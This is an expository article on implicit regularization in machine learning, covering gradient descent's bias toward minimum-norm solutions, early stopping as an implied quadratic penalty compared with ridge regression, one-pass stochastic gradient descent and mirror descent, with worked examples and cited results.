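# Implicit regularization by gradient descent, mini-batch noise and early stopping

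## What gradient descent leaves undetermined, and three senses of an implied penalty

Implicit regularization is a preference for some solutions over others that comes from the training procedure and not from any term in the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Many authors call it implicit bias. Modern neural networks usually have far more adjustable weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, and the training procedure determines which one is found. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, attributes the preference to the algorithm, the starting weights, the way the weights enter the model and the path that training takes. Zhao also cautions that implicit regularization does not guarantee good performance on new data, because that also depends on the data and the model.

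### Loss, weights and steps

A linear model with weights w₁ and w₂ takes an input x = (x₁, x₂) and predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, written w·x for short. A neural network chains many such sums together with simple nonlinear functions in between. In both cases the weight vector w fixes what the model predicts. Each of the n training examples pairs an input xᵢ with a target yᵢ, and the loss L(w) measures how far the predictions miss. For linear regression it is half the mean squared error,

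L(w) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where the half cancels the 2 that differentiation brings down.

The gradient ∇L(w) collects the slopes of the loss, one per weight, and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent picks starting weights w₀ and repeatedly steps the other way:

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η∇L(wₖ).

Here η is the step size, or learning rate. The full gradient is slow to compute on a large data set, so stochastic gradient descent estimates it at each step from a mini-batch of B randomly chosen examples. The estimate is correct on average but noisy.

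Theorists often let η shrink to zero, so that the steps merge into a smooth curve called gradient flow, which obeys dw/dt = −∇L(w). Taking k steps of size η corresponds to following this curve for time t = kη. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2019) point out in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* that gradient descent is the forward Euler method, a basic numerical method for approximating such a curve.

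The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how the gradient changes from place to place. Its largest eigenvalue is the sharpness, the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent converges only if the step size η is below 2 divided by the sharpness. With a larger step size, each update along the sharpest direction overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started.

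An explicit penalty is a term that the modeller deliberately adds to the loss. Ridge regression adds λ times the squared length of the weights, ‖w‖² = w₁² + w₂² + …, to the mean squared error, which amounts to minimizing L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖². Weight decay, common in neural networks, shrinks every weight by a small fixed fraction at each step. Under plain gradient descent this is the same penalty, because the gradient of (λ/2)‖w‖² is λw.

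A model is overparameterized when it has more weights than training examples, and the data then usually cannot determine the weights. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how much freedom this leaves. They trained a network with 1,649,402 weights on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Without data augmentation or weight decay, the network fitted every training image and classified 85.75% of the test images correctly. When they trained it on random labels instead, it again fitted every training image, but its test accuracy fell to 9.78%, about the level of guessing.

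A network that can memorize arbitrary labels can presumably also fit the correct training labels while getting nearly everything else wrong. In *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) went further and asserted, without measuring it, that the vast majority of zero-error solutions for large networks would badly overfit. Ordinary training clearly avoids such solutions, and explicit penalties explain only part of its success. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, weight decay alone moved test accuracy from 85.75% to 86.03%. The effect was bigger on the much larger ImageNet collection, where Zhang and colleagues removed augmentation, weight decay and dropout (which randomly silences parts of the network during training). Accuracy dropped from 77.84% to 59.80%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

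### One data point, two weights

The smallest example of the problem has one training example, with input x = (1, 2) and target 5, and a linear model with two weights. The loss is

L(w) = ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)²,

and it is zero for every w on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. The weights (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0) all lie there. They are all interpolating solutions, meaning weights that fit every training example exactly, yet they disagree about other inputs. For the new input (1, 0) they predict 1, 3 and 5.

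The gradient is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) times the vector (1, 2), so gradient descent can only move the weights along the direction of x, whatever their current values. If w₀ = (0, 0) and η = 0.1, the initial prediction is 0, the error is −5 and the gradient is (−5, −10). The first step therefore leads to (0.5, 1), where the prediction is 2.5. The second step leads to (0.75, 1.5) and the third to (0.875, 1.75). The error halves each time and the weights converge to (1, 2).

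That is the shortest point on the line, with length √5 ≈ 2.24, against 3.16 for (3, 1) and 5 for (5, 0). The preference for short weights comes from the starting point and from each step being a multiple of x, not from the loss.

The step size does not affect the outcome here, as long as training converges. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − 5η. With η = 0.3 the weights overshoot and approach (1, 2) from alternating sides. At η = 0.4 they bounce between two points forever, and above that they diverge. This threshold is 2 divided by the sharpness of 5. Sharpness can't be used to decide which solution is better, because the Hessian of this loss is the same everywhere on the line. Zhang and colleagues observe that, for linear models in general, curvature does not distinguish one interpolating solution from another.

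### The minimum-length theorem

The same argument applies to any underdetermined least-squares problem. Let X be the matrix whose n rows are the inputs and whose d columns correspond to the weights, and let y be the vector of targets, so that L(w) = (1/2n)‖Xw − y‖². If n < d and no row of X is a linear combination of the others, infinitely many w satisfy Xw = y.

*Theorem.* Gradient descent from w₀ = 0, with η below 2 divided by the sharpness, converges to the shortest interpolating solution, w\* = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

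*Proof.* The gradient is

∇L(w) = (1/n) Xᵀ(Xw − y) = (1/n) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ,

a weighted sum of the training inputs. Starting from zero, every wₖ is therefore itself a combination of the inputs.

Next, we show that the weights converge. The errors rₖ = Xwₖ − y obey rₖ₊₁ = (I − (η/n)XXᵀ) rₖ. Since the rows are independent, the eigenvalues of XXᵀ/n are all positive, and the largest equals the sharpness. Each step multiplies the error component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue σ by 1 − ησ, which lies strictly between −1 and 1. The errors therefore shrink geometrically to zero, and so do the weight updates, which are proportional to Xᵀrₖ. The weights approach a limit w\* that fits the data and is still a combination of the inputs.

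Finally, w\* is the shortest. Any other interpolating solution is w\* + z with Xz = 0, so z is perpendicular to every input and hence to w\*. Pythagoras gives ‖w\* + z‖² = ‖w\*‖² + ‖z‖², which exceeds ‖w\*‖² unless z = 0. The formula follows by writing w\* = Xᵀα and solving XXᵀα = y. ∎

When gradient descent starts at a nonzero w₀, its steps are still combinations of the inputs, so the same proof applies to the displacement w − w₀, and training ends at the interpolating solution closest to w₀. In the example, a start at (3, 0) leads to (3.4, 0.8), whose length is 3.49. Training changes only the part of the weights along x and leaves the perpendicular part, (2.4, −1.2), as it was. Weight decay, by contrast, shrinks the perpendicular part, so a tiny ridge penalty leads close to (1, 2) from any start, given enough time. The implied penalty of gradient descent is ‖w − w₀‖², which coincides with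 a vanishing ridge penalty only when w₀ = 0.

The result is robust because most of the proof depends on the direction of the steps. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) points out that mini-batch gradients are also combinations of the inputs, so stochastic gradient descent reaches the same point whenever it reaches zero loss. The paper extends the result to momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one, for training that starts from zero. The result also holds for other losses that, like the squared loss, have a single finite best prediction for each target. Other optimizers, losses and models can lead to different solutions.

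However, shorter weights do not always give better predictions. Zhang and colleagues fitted the MNIST set of handwritten digits exactly with a minimum-length solution, which had weights of length about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. When they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the length rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%. Length can rank solutions within one problem, but it ranked these two representations of the same digits in the wrong order.

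### Three claims about an implied penalty

Authors who write that an optimizer implicitly penalizes something may mean any of three claims:

- (a) The *endpoint claim*: training run to convergence reaches the interpolating solution with the smallest value of some penalty R(w).
- (b) The *stopped-weights claim*: the weights at time t minimize a penalized loss L(w) + Rₜ(w), where the penalty may change with t.
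- (c) The *path claim*: the discrete steps follow gradient flow on a modified loss L(w) + R(w) more closely than they follow gradient flow on L.

The minimum-length theorem applies to the endpoint of training, where the implied penalty is R(w) = ‖w − w₀‖². It does not cover the weights along the way, or training that stops before the loss reaches zero.

The stopped-weights claim covers that case. Gradient flow in the two-weight example, started at zero, follows w(t) = (1 − e^(−5t))·(1, 2). At t = 0.2 the weights are about (0.63, 1.26), which is the ridge solution for λ = 5/(e^(5t) − 1) ≈ 2.9. With one data point, a single λ always matches the stopped weights. Ali and colleagues prove that for any least-squares problem the stopped weights minimize the loss plus some quadratic penalty, but unlike ridge's, this penalty generally treats some directions differently from others.

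For the path claim the standard reference is Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*. They show that full-batch gradient descent stays closer to gradient flow on

L(w) + (η/4)‖∇L(w)‖²

than to gradient flow on L. In the example ‖∇L‖² equals 10L, so with η = 0.1 the modified loss is simply 1.25 times the original. One real step cuts the size of the error from 5 to 2.5. Over the same time, gradient flow on L cuts it to 3.03 and gradient flow on the modified loss to 2.68. The modified loss describes the path better, and yet both flows end at (1, 2), just as gradient descent does.

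So a path claim can hold without any consequence for the endpoint. The added term cannot rank interpolating solutions, because the gradient, and therefore the penalty, is zero at all of them. It can affect the final weights only by changing the path to them. Barrett and Dherin give an example with a model that predicts abx, where a and b are the weights. In this model, a larger step size leads to a different solution with a smaller weight norm.

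The first two claims have the opposite weakness, because they are empty unless the penalty is restricted in some way. Any endpoint minimizes the squared distance to itself. Similarly, if L is convex and training stops at weights v, then v minimizes the penalized loss L(w) − ∇L(v)·w, but writing down that loss requires already knowing v. These claims are informative only if the penalty is simple, or at least computable without knowing the final weights. The quadratic penalties that Ali and colleagues derive meet this condition, because they depend on the inputs and the stopping time but not on the targets.

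Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, give a way to measure an implied penalty. If stopped weights minimize L + R, then ∇R = −∇L at those weights. They choose a family of candidate penalties and fit its coefficients to that equation. At t = 0.2 in the example, −∇L is 1.84·(1, 2) and the weights are 0.63·(1, 2), so the fit recovers λ ≈ 2.9. At a solution that fits the data exactly, ∇L is zero and the fit returns no penalty, so this method cannot detect endpoint preferences. A second version compares every weight update with the full loss gradient and attributes the difference to a penalty, which is closer to the path claim.

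They count an estimate as successful if it matches a value that theory predicts, or if retraining with the estimated penalty, and without the feature that the penalty replaces, recovers the original weights. The retraining test is more practical for deep networks, where theory seldom supplies a value. They acknowledge that passing it shows that the two procedures are equivalent on the training set, but that the penalty need not have operated during the original training.

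### Origins

These ideas are older than deep learning. Rosasco's MIT lecture slides, *Implicit Regularization*, date the convergence of such iterations to minimum-length solutions to the 1950s. *A Unified Approach to Controlling Implicit Regularization via Mirror Descent* (2023) credits the closest-to-start result to Engl and colleagues in 1996, "and possibly earlier". Ali and colleagues trace early stopping, which means ending training before the loss has converged, to Strand's *Theory and Methods Related to the Singular-Function Expansion and Landweber's Iteration* (1974). Landweber's iteration is gradient descent on least squares, and Strand analysed how a generalized form of it recovers an unknown function from an integral equation. In neural networks, early stopping goes back at least to Morgan and Bourlard's *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets* (1989). They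 trained on German speech data and stopped once accuracy on held-out data no longer improved, and a network with ten times the weights of the best one scored only 3.1 percentage points lower. The current wave of work followed Neyshabur and colleagues in 2014, who found that 32 hidden units were enough to fit MNIST perfectly and that test error kept falling as they added more, with no explicit penalty. They suggested that the optimizer favoured solutions of low complexity, perhaps small norm, but said they did not know the right measure of complexity. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, still consider many fundamental questions about the effect open.

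## Early stopping in linear regression as a quadratic penalty

In linear regression, gradient flow on the squared loss has a closed-form solution, so we can write down the weights at any time t and solve exactly for the quadratic penalty for which they minimize the penalized loss. With more than one training example, this is almost never the ridge penalty.

### One direction at a time

The loss L(w) = (1/2n)‖Xw − y‖² has Hessian H = XᵀX/n, whose eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space. The eigenvalue s of a unit eigenvector v is the average of (xᵢ·v)² over the training inputs, which is the variance of the inputs along v if they average to zero. The largest eigenvalue is the sharpness.

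Let c = v·w be the coordinate of the weights along v, and let b = v·Xᵀy/n. The component of dw/dt = −∇L(w) along v is

dc/dt = b − sc.

Each direction has its own equation, and no other coordinate appears in it. Starting from c = 0, the solution is

c(t) = (1 − e^(−ts)) · b/s.

Here b/s is the coordinate along v of the minimum-norm least-squares solution, to which gradient flow converges. Stopping at time t multiplies this coordinate by 1 − e^(−ts), which statisticians call a shrinkage factor. If s = 0, no training input has a component along v, so b is also zero and the weights never move in that direction.

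For ridge regression, setting the gradient of L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² to zero gives (s + λ)c = b, so ridge keeps the fraction s/(s + λ) of b/s. Ali and colleagues compare ridge with early stopping at λ = 1/t, where ridge's fraction becomes ts/(1 + ts). Both fractions are close to ts when ts is small and approach 1 when it is large. Early stopping approaches 1 much faster, since it falls short by e^(−ts) while ridge falls short by 1/(1 + ts).

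Early stopping and the quadratic penalty both shrink the weights most in directions where the inputs vary least. This makes sense because the training data determine the weights poorly in those directions. If the targets contain independent noise of variance σ², the noise in the least-squares weight b/s has variance σ²/(ns), which grows as the input variance s gets smaller.

### The exact penalty

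Suppose we add to the loss a penalty ½qc² that has its own strength q in each direction. The minimizer is then c = b/(s + q). For this to equal the stopped weights we need s + q = s/(1 − e^(−ts)), and therefore

q = s/(e^(ts) − 1).

Ali and colleagues showed that the weights at time t are the unique minimizer of L(w) + ½ Σ q(sᵢ)(vᵢ·w)², where the sum runs over all directions. At s = 0, q(s) is the limit of its formula, 1/t. The table gives the numbers for t = 10, with ridge at λ = 0.1.

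| Variance s | Early stopping keeps | Ridge keeps | Implied penalty q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.995% | 90.9% | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 63.2% | 50.0% | 0.058 |
| 0.01 | 9.5% | 9.1% | 0.095 |

In the low-variance direction, the implied penalty is nearly ridge's 0.1, so the two methods agree. In the high-variance direction, it is nearly zero, while ridge removes a tenth of the coefficient. The implied penalty never exceeds 1/t, so early stopping keeps at least as much of each coefficient as ridge does at λ = 1/t.

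Unlike λ, the strengths q depend on the data and on t. Doubling every input quadruples every variance, so a direction with s = 0.1 then has s = 0.4. At t = 10, its implied penalty drops from 0.058 to 0.0075, whereas a fixed λ = 0.1 would stay the same. The strengths also fall at different rates as training continues, roughly as 1/t in directions training has barely begun to fit and exponentially in those it has nearly finished fitting. A single λ can match all of them only if every direction that the inputs occupy has the same variance.

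Nobody would choose such a penalty before seeing the inputs. Ali and colleagues give it a Bayesian interpretation. If the noise is normal, the stopped weights are the best estimate under a normal prior on the true weights, with variance σ²/(nq) in each direction. Under this prior, the weights tend to be larger in the directions where the inputs happen to vary more.

The same calculation works for gradient descent with finite steps. After k steps of size η, the fraction still missing is a = (1 − ηs)^k instead of e^(−ts), and the implied penalty is sa/(1 − a). Ali and colleagues prove this for step sizes below 1 divided by the sharpness. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova, 2024) extends the result to any schedule η₁, η₂, …, with a = (1 − η₁s)(1 − η₂s)⋯, as long as a is not 1 in any direction with s > 0.

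Sonthalia and colleagues also allow larger steps, which can make both a and the penalty negative. In the two-weight example, s = 5 along x, so one step of size 0.3 overshoots to 1.5·(1, 2). This gives a = −0.5 and an implied penalty of −5/3, which favors longer weight vectors. They also prove a partial converse. If each direction has its own step size 1/(s + λ), a single step from zero gives b/(s + λ), exactly the ridge solution. They present this as a way to compare the methods, not as a recipe for training.

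### Bounds on the error relative to ridge

The resemblance between the shrinkage factors matters mostly because it carries over to the errors. Suppose the targets are y = Xβ plus noise, where β holds the true weights and the noise has mean zero, variance σ² and no correlation between examples. The expected squared distance from the stopped weights to β is then

Σᵢ [ (vᵢ·β)² e^(−2tsᵢ) + (σ²/n)(1 − e^(−tsᵢ))²/sᵢ ],

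and for ridge it is

Σᵢ [ (vᵢ·β)² λ²/(sᵢ + λ)² + (σ²/n) sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ)² ].

In both sums, the part with β is the signal that shrinkage removes, and the part with σ² is the noise that remains.

Ali and colleagues compare the sums term by term at λ = 1/t. Since e^(−x) ≤ 1/(1 + x) for x ≥ 0, early stopping never removes more signal than ridge. Since 1 − e^(−x) ≤ 1.2985·x/(1 + x), its variance is at most 1.2985² ≈ 1.6862 times ridge's. So gradient flow's total error is at most 1.69 times ridge's, at every t and for every β.

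The proof requires no assumptions about the inputs, and the same bound holds for prediction error at the training inputs. The bound is rather pessimistic because the noise ratio peaks near ts = 1.8, where the signal term is only about 0.21 times ridge's. The total error ratio therefore comes close to 1.69 only if noise makes up nearly all of the error.

Prediction at new inputs is harder to analyse because the new inputs may vary most in directions that are not eigenvectors of H, and errors in different directions then interact. Ali and colleagues remove these interactions by averaging over true weights β with mean zero, the same variance in every direction and no correlations. On that average, the 1.69 bound also holds for new inputs. They wrote that they did not know whether it holds for each fixed β.

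Under the same averaging, the error at the best stopping time is between 1 and 1.2147 times the error at the best ridge penalty, whether measured on the weights, the predictions at the training inputs or the predictions at new inputs. The ratio cannot fall below 1 because, for signals without a preferred direction, ridge with the right λ is the best possible estimator when signal and noise are normal. The same bound holds without normality because the errors of both methods depend only on means and variances.

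In their simulation with 500 examples, 1,000 weights and uncorrelated Gaussian inputs, the ratio never exceeded 1.2164 along the path, and the two minimum errors differed by a factor of 1.0036. Pairing stopped and ridge weights of equal length, instead of setting λ = 1/t, reduced the largest ratio to 1.0050. They had no theory for why this pairing works so much better.

### Signals with a preferred direction

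Real signals often have a preferred direction. In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) drop the averaging and compare errors at new inputs separately for each problem. They assume that the average target is a linear function of the input (the problem is well specified), that the inputs are linear combinations of independent variables without heavy tails, and that the signal is at most a fixed multiple of the noise.

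For every such problem, every n and every λ ≥ 0, they prove that some stopping time brings the error of gradient descent within a constant factor of ridge's, with high probability over the training inputs. The constant depends on the tails of the inputs and on the signal-to-noise limit, but not on n, the number of weights or the true weights. The stopping time is t = 1/λ again, except where ridge itself predicts so poorly that stopping at t = 0 does about as well. This largely settles the question that Ali and colleagues left open, although the constant may be larger than 1.69. (The proof for a single fixed β compares a high-probability bound for gradient descent with an average bound for ridge. The fully matched version averages over the signs of the true coordinates, which Wu and colleagues regard as a technicality.)

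There is no such guarantee in the other direction. Consider problems in which the i-th largest variance is of order i^(−a), with a > 1, and a number r ≥ 0 describes how strongly the true weights concentrate in high-variance directions. (Precisely, Σᵢ sᵢ^(1−2r)(vᵢ·β)² has to stay bounded, where sᵢ and vᵢ now refer to the whole population of inputs.) No method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than n^(−2ar/(1+2ar)) on every such problem. Gradient descent with a suitable stopping time reaches that rate for all r, but ridge reaches it only up to r = 1. For larger r, there are problems on which ridge's error shrinks no faster than n^(−2a/(1+2a)), whatever the value of λ. With a = 2 and r = 2, the exponents are −8/9 for early stopping and −4/5 for ridge. At a million examples, ridge's error is then about 3.4 times larger, ignoring constants.

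In the first row of the table, ridge loses 9.1% and early stopping only 0.005%. Ridge's loss is a serious error when most of the signal lies in high-variance directions. Reducing λ would recover the lost signal, but would also admit more noise from all the low-variance directions. Early stopping faces less of this trade-off. Wu and colleagues credit Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto with noticing the advantage in 2007, based on the best upper bounds then available for each method. Comparing upper bounds cannot establish that one method is better, and the newer proof instead compares an upper bound for gradient descent with a lower bound for ridge.

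### Why early stopping still misses the optimum

Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Regularization for High-Dimensional Gradient Descent*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They prove that plain gradient descent, with any constant step size and any number of steps, cannot match the error of optimally tuned ridge except in degenerate cases, whereas gradient descent on the loss with the right ridge penalty can get arbitrarily close to that error. They also assume a signal with no preferred direction.

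The argument is easiest to follow in one direction. Let ρ be the average squared true weight in each direction, and let g be the fraction of b/s that a method keeps. The expected squared error in that direction is

ρ(1 − g)² + σ²g²/(ns),

which is smallest at g = s/(s + λ\*), with λ\* = σ²/(nρ). This is ridge's shrinkage factor, with the same λ\* in every direction. Ridge can therefore be optimal everywhere at once. Early stopping would need 1 − e^(−ts) = s/(s + λ\*), which means

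t = ln(1 + s/λ\*)/s.

The best stopping time is shorter for directions with larger variances, so any single t is too long for some directions or too short for others, unless all the positive variances are equal.

A small example with two directions, s = 1 and s = 0.01, shows how much error this adds. If σ²/n = 0.1 and ρ = 1, then λ\* = 0.1, and the ideal stopping times are 2.4 for the first direction and 9.5 for the second. Ridge with λ = 0.1 has a total squared error in the weights of 1.000. The best single stopping time is t ≈ 9.5, which gives an error of 1.009, less than one percent higher.

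If the whole signal instead lies in the direction with s = 1 and the true weights keep the same length, the squared true weights are 2 and 0. The best ridge penalty is then about 0.175 and leaves an error of 0.146. Stopping at t ≈ 2.7 leaves an error of 0.103, which is 29% less.

The theorems do not conflict. Wu and colleagues ignore constant factors, so they treat a ratio of 1.009 or even 1.21 as a tie, while Stark and Steinberger ask whether the two errors are exactly equal. Stark and Steinberger also choose signals for which ridge is optimal, and Wu and colleagues agree that early stopping and ridge have the same rates there. Early stopping gives large gains only when the signal lines up with the high-variance directions. Stark and Steinberger acknowledge that their results fail when the true weights point along the leading eigenvector of H.

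Early stopping can be much better than an explicit penalty if there is reason to expect the signal in the high-variance directions. Otherwise, the explicit penalty has a small edge. Both methods still need tuning, since the best t and the best λ depend on the noise and the signal, which are unknown. Stark and Steinberger estimate λ\* from the training data. Their estimate takes about as much computation as solving one ridge problem, while cross-validation over a grid of r values takes about r times as much.

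### When a ridge penalty makes stopping early pointless

Modellers often use an explicit penalty and early stopping together. Gradient flow on the loss with a ridge penalty λ keeps the fraction

(s/(s + λ)) · (1 − e^(−t(s+λ)))

of b/s in a direction of variance s. This fraction starts at zero and rises towards ridge's s/(s + λ) without ever passing it. The ideal fraction, for a signal with no preferred direction, is s/(s + λ\*).

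If λ ≥ λ\*, the endpoint is at or below the ideal in every direction, so training moves each direction steadily closer to its ideal. The error falls throughout training, and stopping early gains nothing. If λ < λ\*, every direction eventually passes its ideal, and some finite stopping time gives lower error than training to convergence.

Sonthalia et al. and, independently, Stark and Steinberger proved this for discrete gradient descent. Stark and Steinberger use a constant step size of at most 1/(s₁ + λ), where s₁ is the sharpness of the unpenalized loss. Training still converges with step sizes up to twice that limit, but then they guarantee only that the error measured at every second step falls. In their simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 weights, the error of plain gradient descent fell and then rose, while the error with the optimal penalty fell steadily to that of optimally tuned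 ridge regression.

Sonthalia and colleagues allow the step size to change during training, which adds a second way for early stopping to become useless. If the step sizes add up to infinity, as they do when η is constant or shrinks like 1/k, unpenalized training eventually overfits and some earlier stopping point is better. If their sum is finite, as with η/k² or exponential decay, the schedule limits total training time however many steps one takes. If that limit is low enough, no earlier stopping point is better.

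They also estimate when to stop. Each direction has an ideal training time, ln((s + λ\*)/(λ\* − λ))/(s + λ), which becomes the formula from the previous section at λ = 0 and grows without limit as λ approaches λ\*. They replace s with the average of the positive variances and stop once the step sizes add up to the result. To test this rule, they used 1,000 real images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 as inputs but generated the true weights and the noise. They ran six schedules for 500 steps and averaged over 800 draws of the weights and noise.

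On MNIST without a penalty, stopping early helped under every schedule except the exponentially decaying one, which shrank too quickly. Even where the estimated stopping time differed noticeably from the best one, the errors at the two times were very similar. With a penalty of λ\*/2 the gain from stopping was smaller, and with 1.5λ\* the error kept falling. The results on CIFAR-10 followed the same pattern. Because the targets were synthetic and had no preferred direction, the experiment confirms the calculation on realistic inputs but does not show that real targets behave the same way.

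### One-pass stochastic gradient descent

Wu and colleagues also compare early-stopped gradient descent with stochastic gradient descent that uses each training example exactly once, one at a time, with a step size that decays exponentially in stages. A single pass also regularizes because it limits training time. With a stable step size, it can't imitate a ridge penalty much smaller than log(n)/n, whereas full-batch gradient descent can keep reusing the same examples indefinitely.

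The limit increases the error when much of the signal lies in low-variance directions, which take a long time to fit. For the power-law problems above, one-pass training reaches the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, only if r ≥ (a − 1)/(2a). With a = 2 and r = 0.1, the error of one-pass training shrinks like n^(−0.2), compared with n^(−0.29) for gradient descent.

One-pass stochastic gradient descent can also have a much lower error than gradient descent. Wu and colleagues construct a problem with one important direction, where the inputs have variance n^(−0.9) and the true weight is n^0.45, and at least n² other directions with a total variance of about 1 and true weights of zero. Gradient descent has an error of at least order n^(−0.2) at any stopping time, while one pass of stochastic gradient descent has an error of order log(n)/n.

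The unimportant directions cause the difference. Each training input has a sizeable component in them that is almost perpendicular to those of all the other inputs, so gradient descent can fit part of every target with weights that are useless for new inputs. This affects the important direction like a ridge penalty of about 1/n that the modeller cannot switch off. When the variance is n^(−0.9), such a penalty removes a fraction of about n^(−0.1) of the coefficient, which gives n^(−0.2) when squared. The lower bound holds even without noise and when training runs to convergence, so the shortest interpolating solution is a poor choice here. One-pass training uses each example only once, and its error in the important direction can shrink exponentially.

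Such cases disappear if the variances decay quickly and without a long flat tail, as they do under power laws with a > 1 and exponential decay. Then the error of gradient descent with a good stopping time is at most a constant factor larger than that of one-pass training, and sometimes far smaller. The spectra that fail this condition are closely related to those that permit *benign overfitting*, in which a model fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts well.

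Multi-pass training, with each pass visiting every example once, includes both methods as special cases. Stopping after the first pass gives one-pass training, and many passes with tiny steps approach gradient flow. Wu and colleagues ask whether a well-chosen number of passes would beat the better of the two methods. They note that drawing examples with replacement lacks this flexibility, since it is no better than gradient descent for linear regression.

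### Other convex losses

Outside least squares, the Hessian changes along the optimization path, so gradient descent no longer evolves independently along each eigenvector. Nobody has a formula for the exact penalty in this setting, but several results bound the distance between the early-stopped iterate and a ridge solution.

Suggala, Prasad and Ravikumar (2018), in *Connecting Optimization and Regularization Paths*, consider losses whose curvature in every direction lies between two positive numbers m and M. The lower limit is called strong convexity. They match each time t to a ridge penalty and bound the distance between the weights at time t and the ridge weights by a quantity of order e^(−mt) − e^(−Mt). The bound is small at the start, when both sets of weights are near the starting point, and at the end, when both are near the minimum. It is zero throughout if m = M, which in least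 squares means that all the variances are equal and the implied penalty is ridge's.

This bound does not cover a linear model with more weights than examples, because the loss is flat in some directions and m would be zero. Suggala and colleagues show that the positive lower limit matters by giving a convex function of two variables on which gradient flow and the path of ridge solutions end at different minimizers. As its penalty shrinks, ridge always approaches the minimizer closest to the starting point, but gradient flow on this function drifts sideways as it descends. The minimum-length theorem rules out this drift in least squares.

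Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, give up closeness at each point in exchange for generality. They require only that the loss is convex, that its curvature is at most M, and that η ≤ 1/M. For gradient descent from w₀, with t = kη, they prove that every point z satisfies

L(wₖ) − L(z) ≤ (1/2t)(‖w₀ − z‖² − ‖wₖ − z‖²).

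The proof tracks the squared distance from wⱼ to z, which falls in one step by 2η∇L(wⱼ)·(wⱼ − z) − η²‖∇L(wⱼ)‖². By convexity, the first term is at least 2η(L(wⱼ) − L(z)). The curvature limit ensures that the step lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇L(wⱼ)‖². Combining the two bounds shows that the squared distance falls by at least 2η(L(wⱼ₊₁) − L(z)). Since the loss never rises, L(wⱼ₊₁) is at least L(wₖ), and summing over all k steps gives the inequality.

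Optimization textbooks use a weaker version of it, with z at the minimum and the last term dropped, to show that gradient descent converges. Keeping z free turns it into a comparison with ridge. For a start at zero, Paik and colleagues deduce that

L(wₖ) + (1/4t)‖wₖ‖² ≤ min over z of [ L(z) + (1/t)‖z‖² ].

The left side is the ridge objective with λ = 1/(2t) at the stopped weights, and the right side is the minimum of the ridge objective with λ = 2/t. The stopped weights need not minimize either objective, but the left side lies between the minima of the two objectives.

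The inequality also limits how far apart the weights themselves can be. Let ŵ be the ridge solution for λ = 1/t. The ridge objective has curvature at least 1/t in every direction, so at wₖ it exceeds its minimum by at least (1/2t)‖wₖ − ŵ‖². Combining this with the inequality at z = ŵ gives 2‖wₖ − ŵ‖² ≤ ‖wₖ‖². The angle between the two weight vectors is therefore at most 45 degrees, and the length of wₖ is between 0.585 and 3.415 times that of ŵ. Wu and colleagues quote the same limits from earlier work. These limits are much looser than the percentages for least squares, but they hold for every convex loss with bounded curvature, including logistic regression.

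### Mirror descent

Gradient descent leads to squared length because it measures steps in ordinary distance. Mirror descent measures them with a convex function φ chosen in advance. Its update is ∇φ(wₖ₊₁) = ∇φ(wₖ) − η∇L(wₖ), and φ(w) = ½‖w‖² gives back gradient descent. The matching notion of distance is the *Bregman divergence*,

D(u, v) = φ(u) − φ(v) − ∇φ(v)·(u − v),

the amount by which φ at u exceeds its linear approximation from v.

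Paik and colleagues prove the same inequality with D in place of half the squared distance:

L(wₖ) − L(z) ≤ (1/t)(D(z, w₀) − D(z, wₖ)).

Early-stopped mirror descent therefore resembles minimizing the loss with the penalty (1/t)·D(w, w₀), where D(w, w₀) is the divergence from the starting point. Suggala and colleagues had already bounded the distance between the early-stopped and penalized solutions for strongly convex losses, provided that φ does not curve too sharply in the region that training passes through.

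For a linear loss, early stopping matches an explicit penalty exactly, because the gradient is the same everywhere. The best-known example is exponentiated gradient descent, which applies to weights that are positive and add up to 1. Each step multiplies every weight by e^(−η × its gradient) and rescales the total to 1. With a constant gradient g and equal starting weights, the weights at time t are proportional to e^(−tg), which minimizes the loss plus 1/t times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal weights. Gradient descent on a linear loss likewise matches ridge exactly. Early stopping and an explicit penalty differ only because the gradient changes during training, so in least squares they agree in the directions that training has barely begun to fit.

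For general convex losses, the comparison is looser. For exponentiated gradient descent with d weights, the direct counterpart of the ridge comparison uses the square of the sum of absolute differences from equal weights. Its two penalty strengths differ by a factor of 2d + 2, compared with 4 for gradient descent, so the comparison is nearly useless in high dimensions. Once the weights have moved a fixed distance from their equal start, Paik and colleagues reduce the factor to order log d by leaving the sum unsquared. Their experiments on linear, logistic and Poisson regression suggest that even this factor is too cautious, since the stopped and penalized solutions stayed close in training loss, prediction error and weights.

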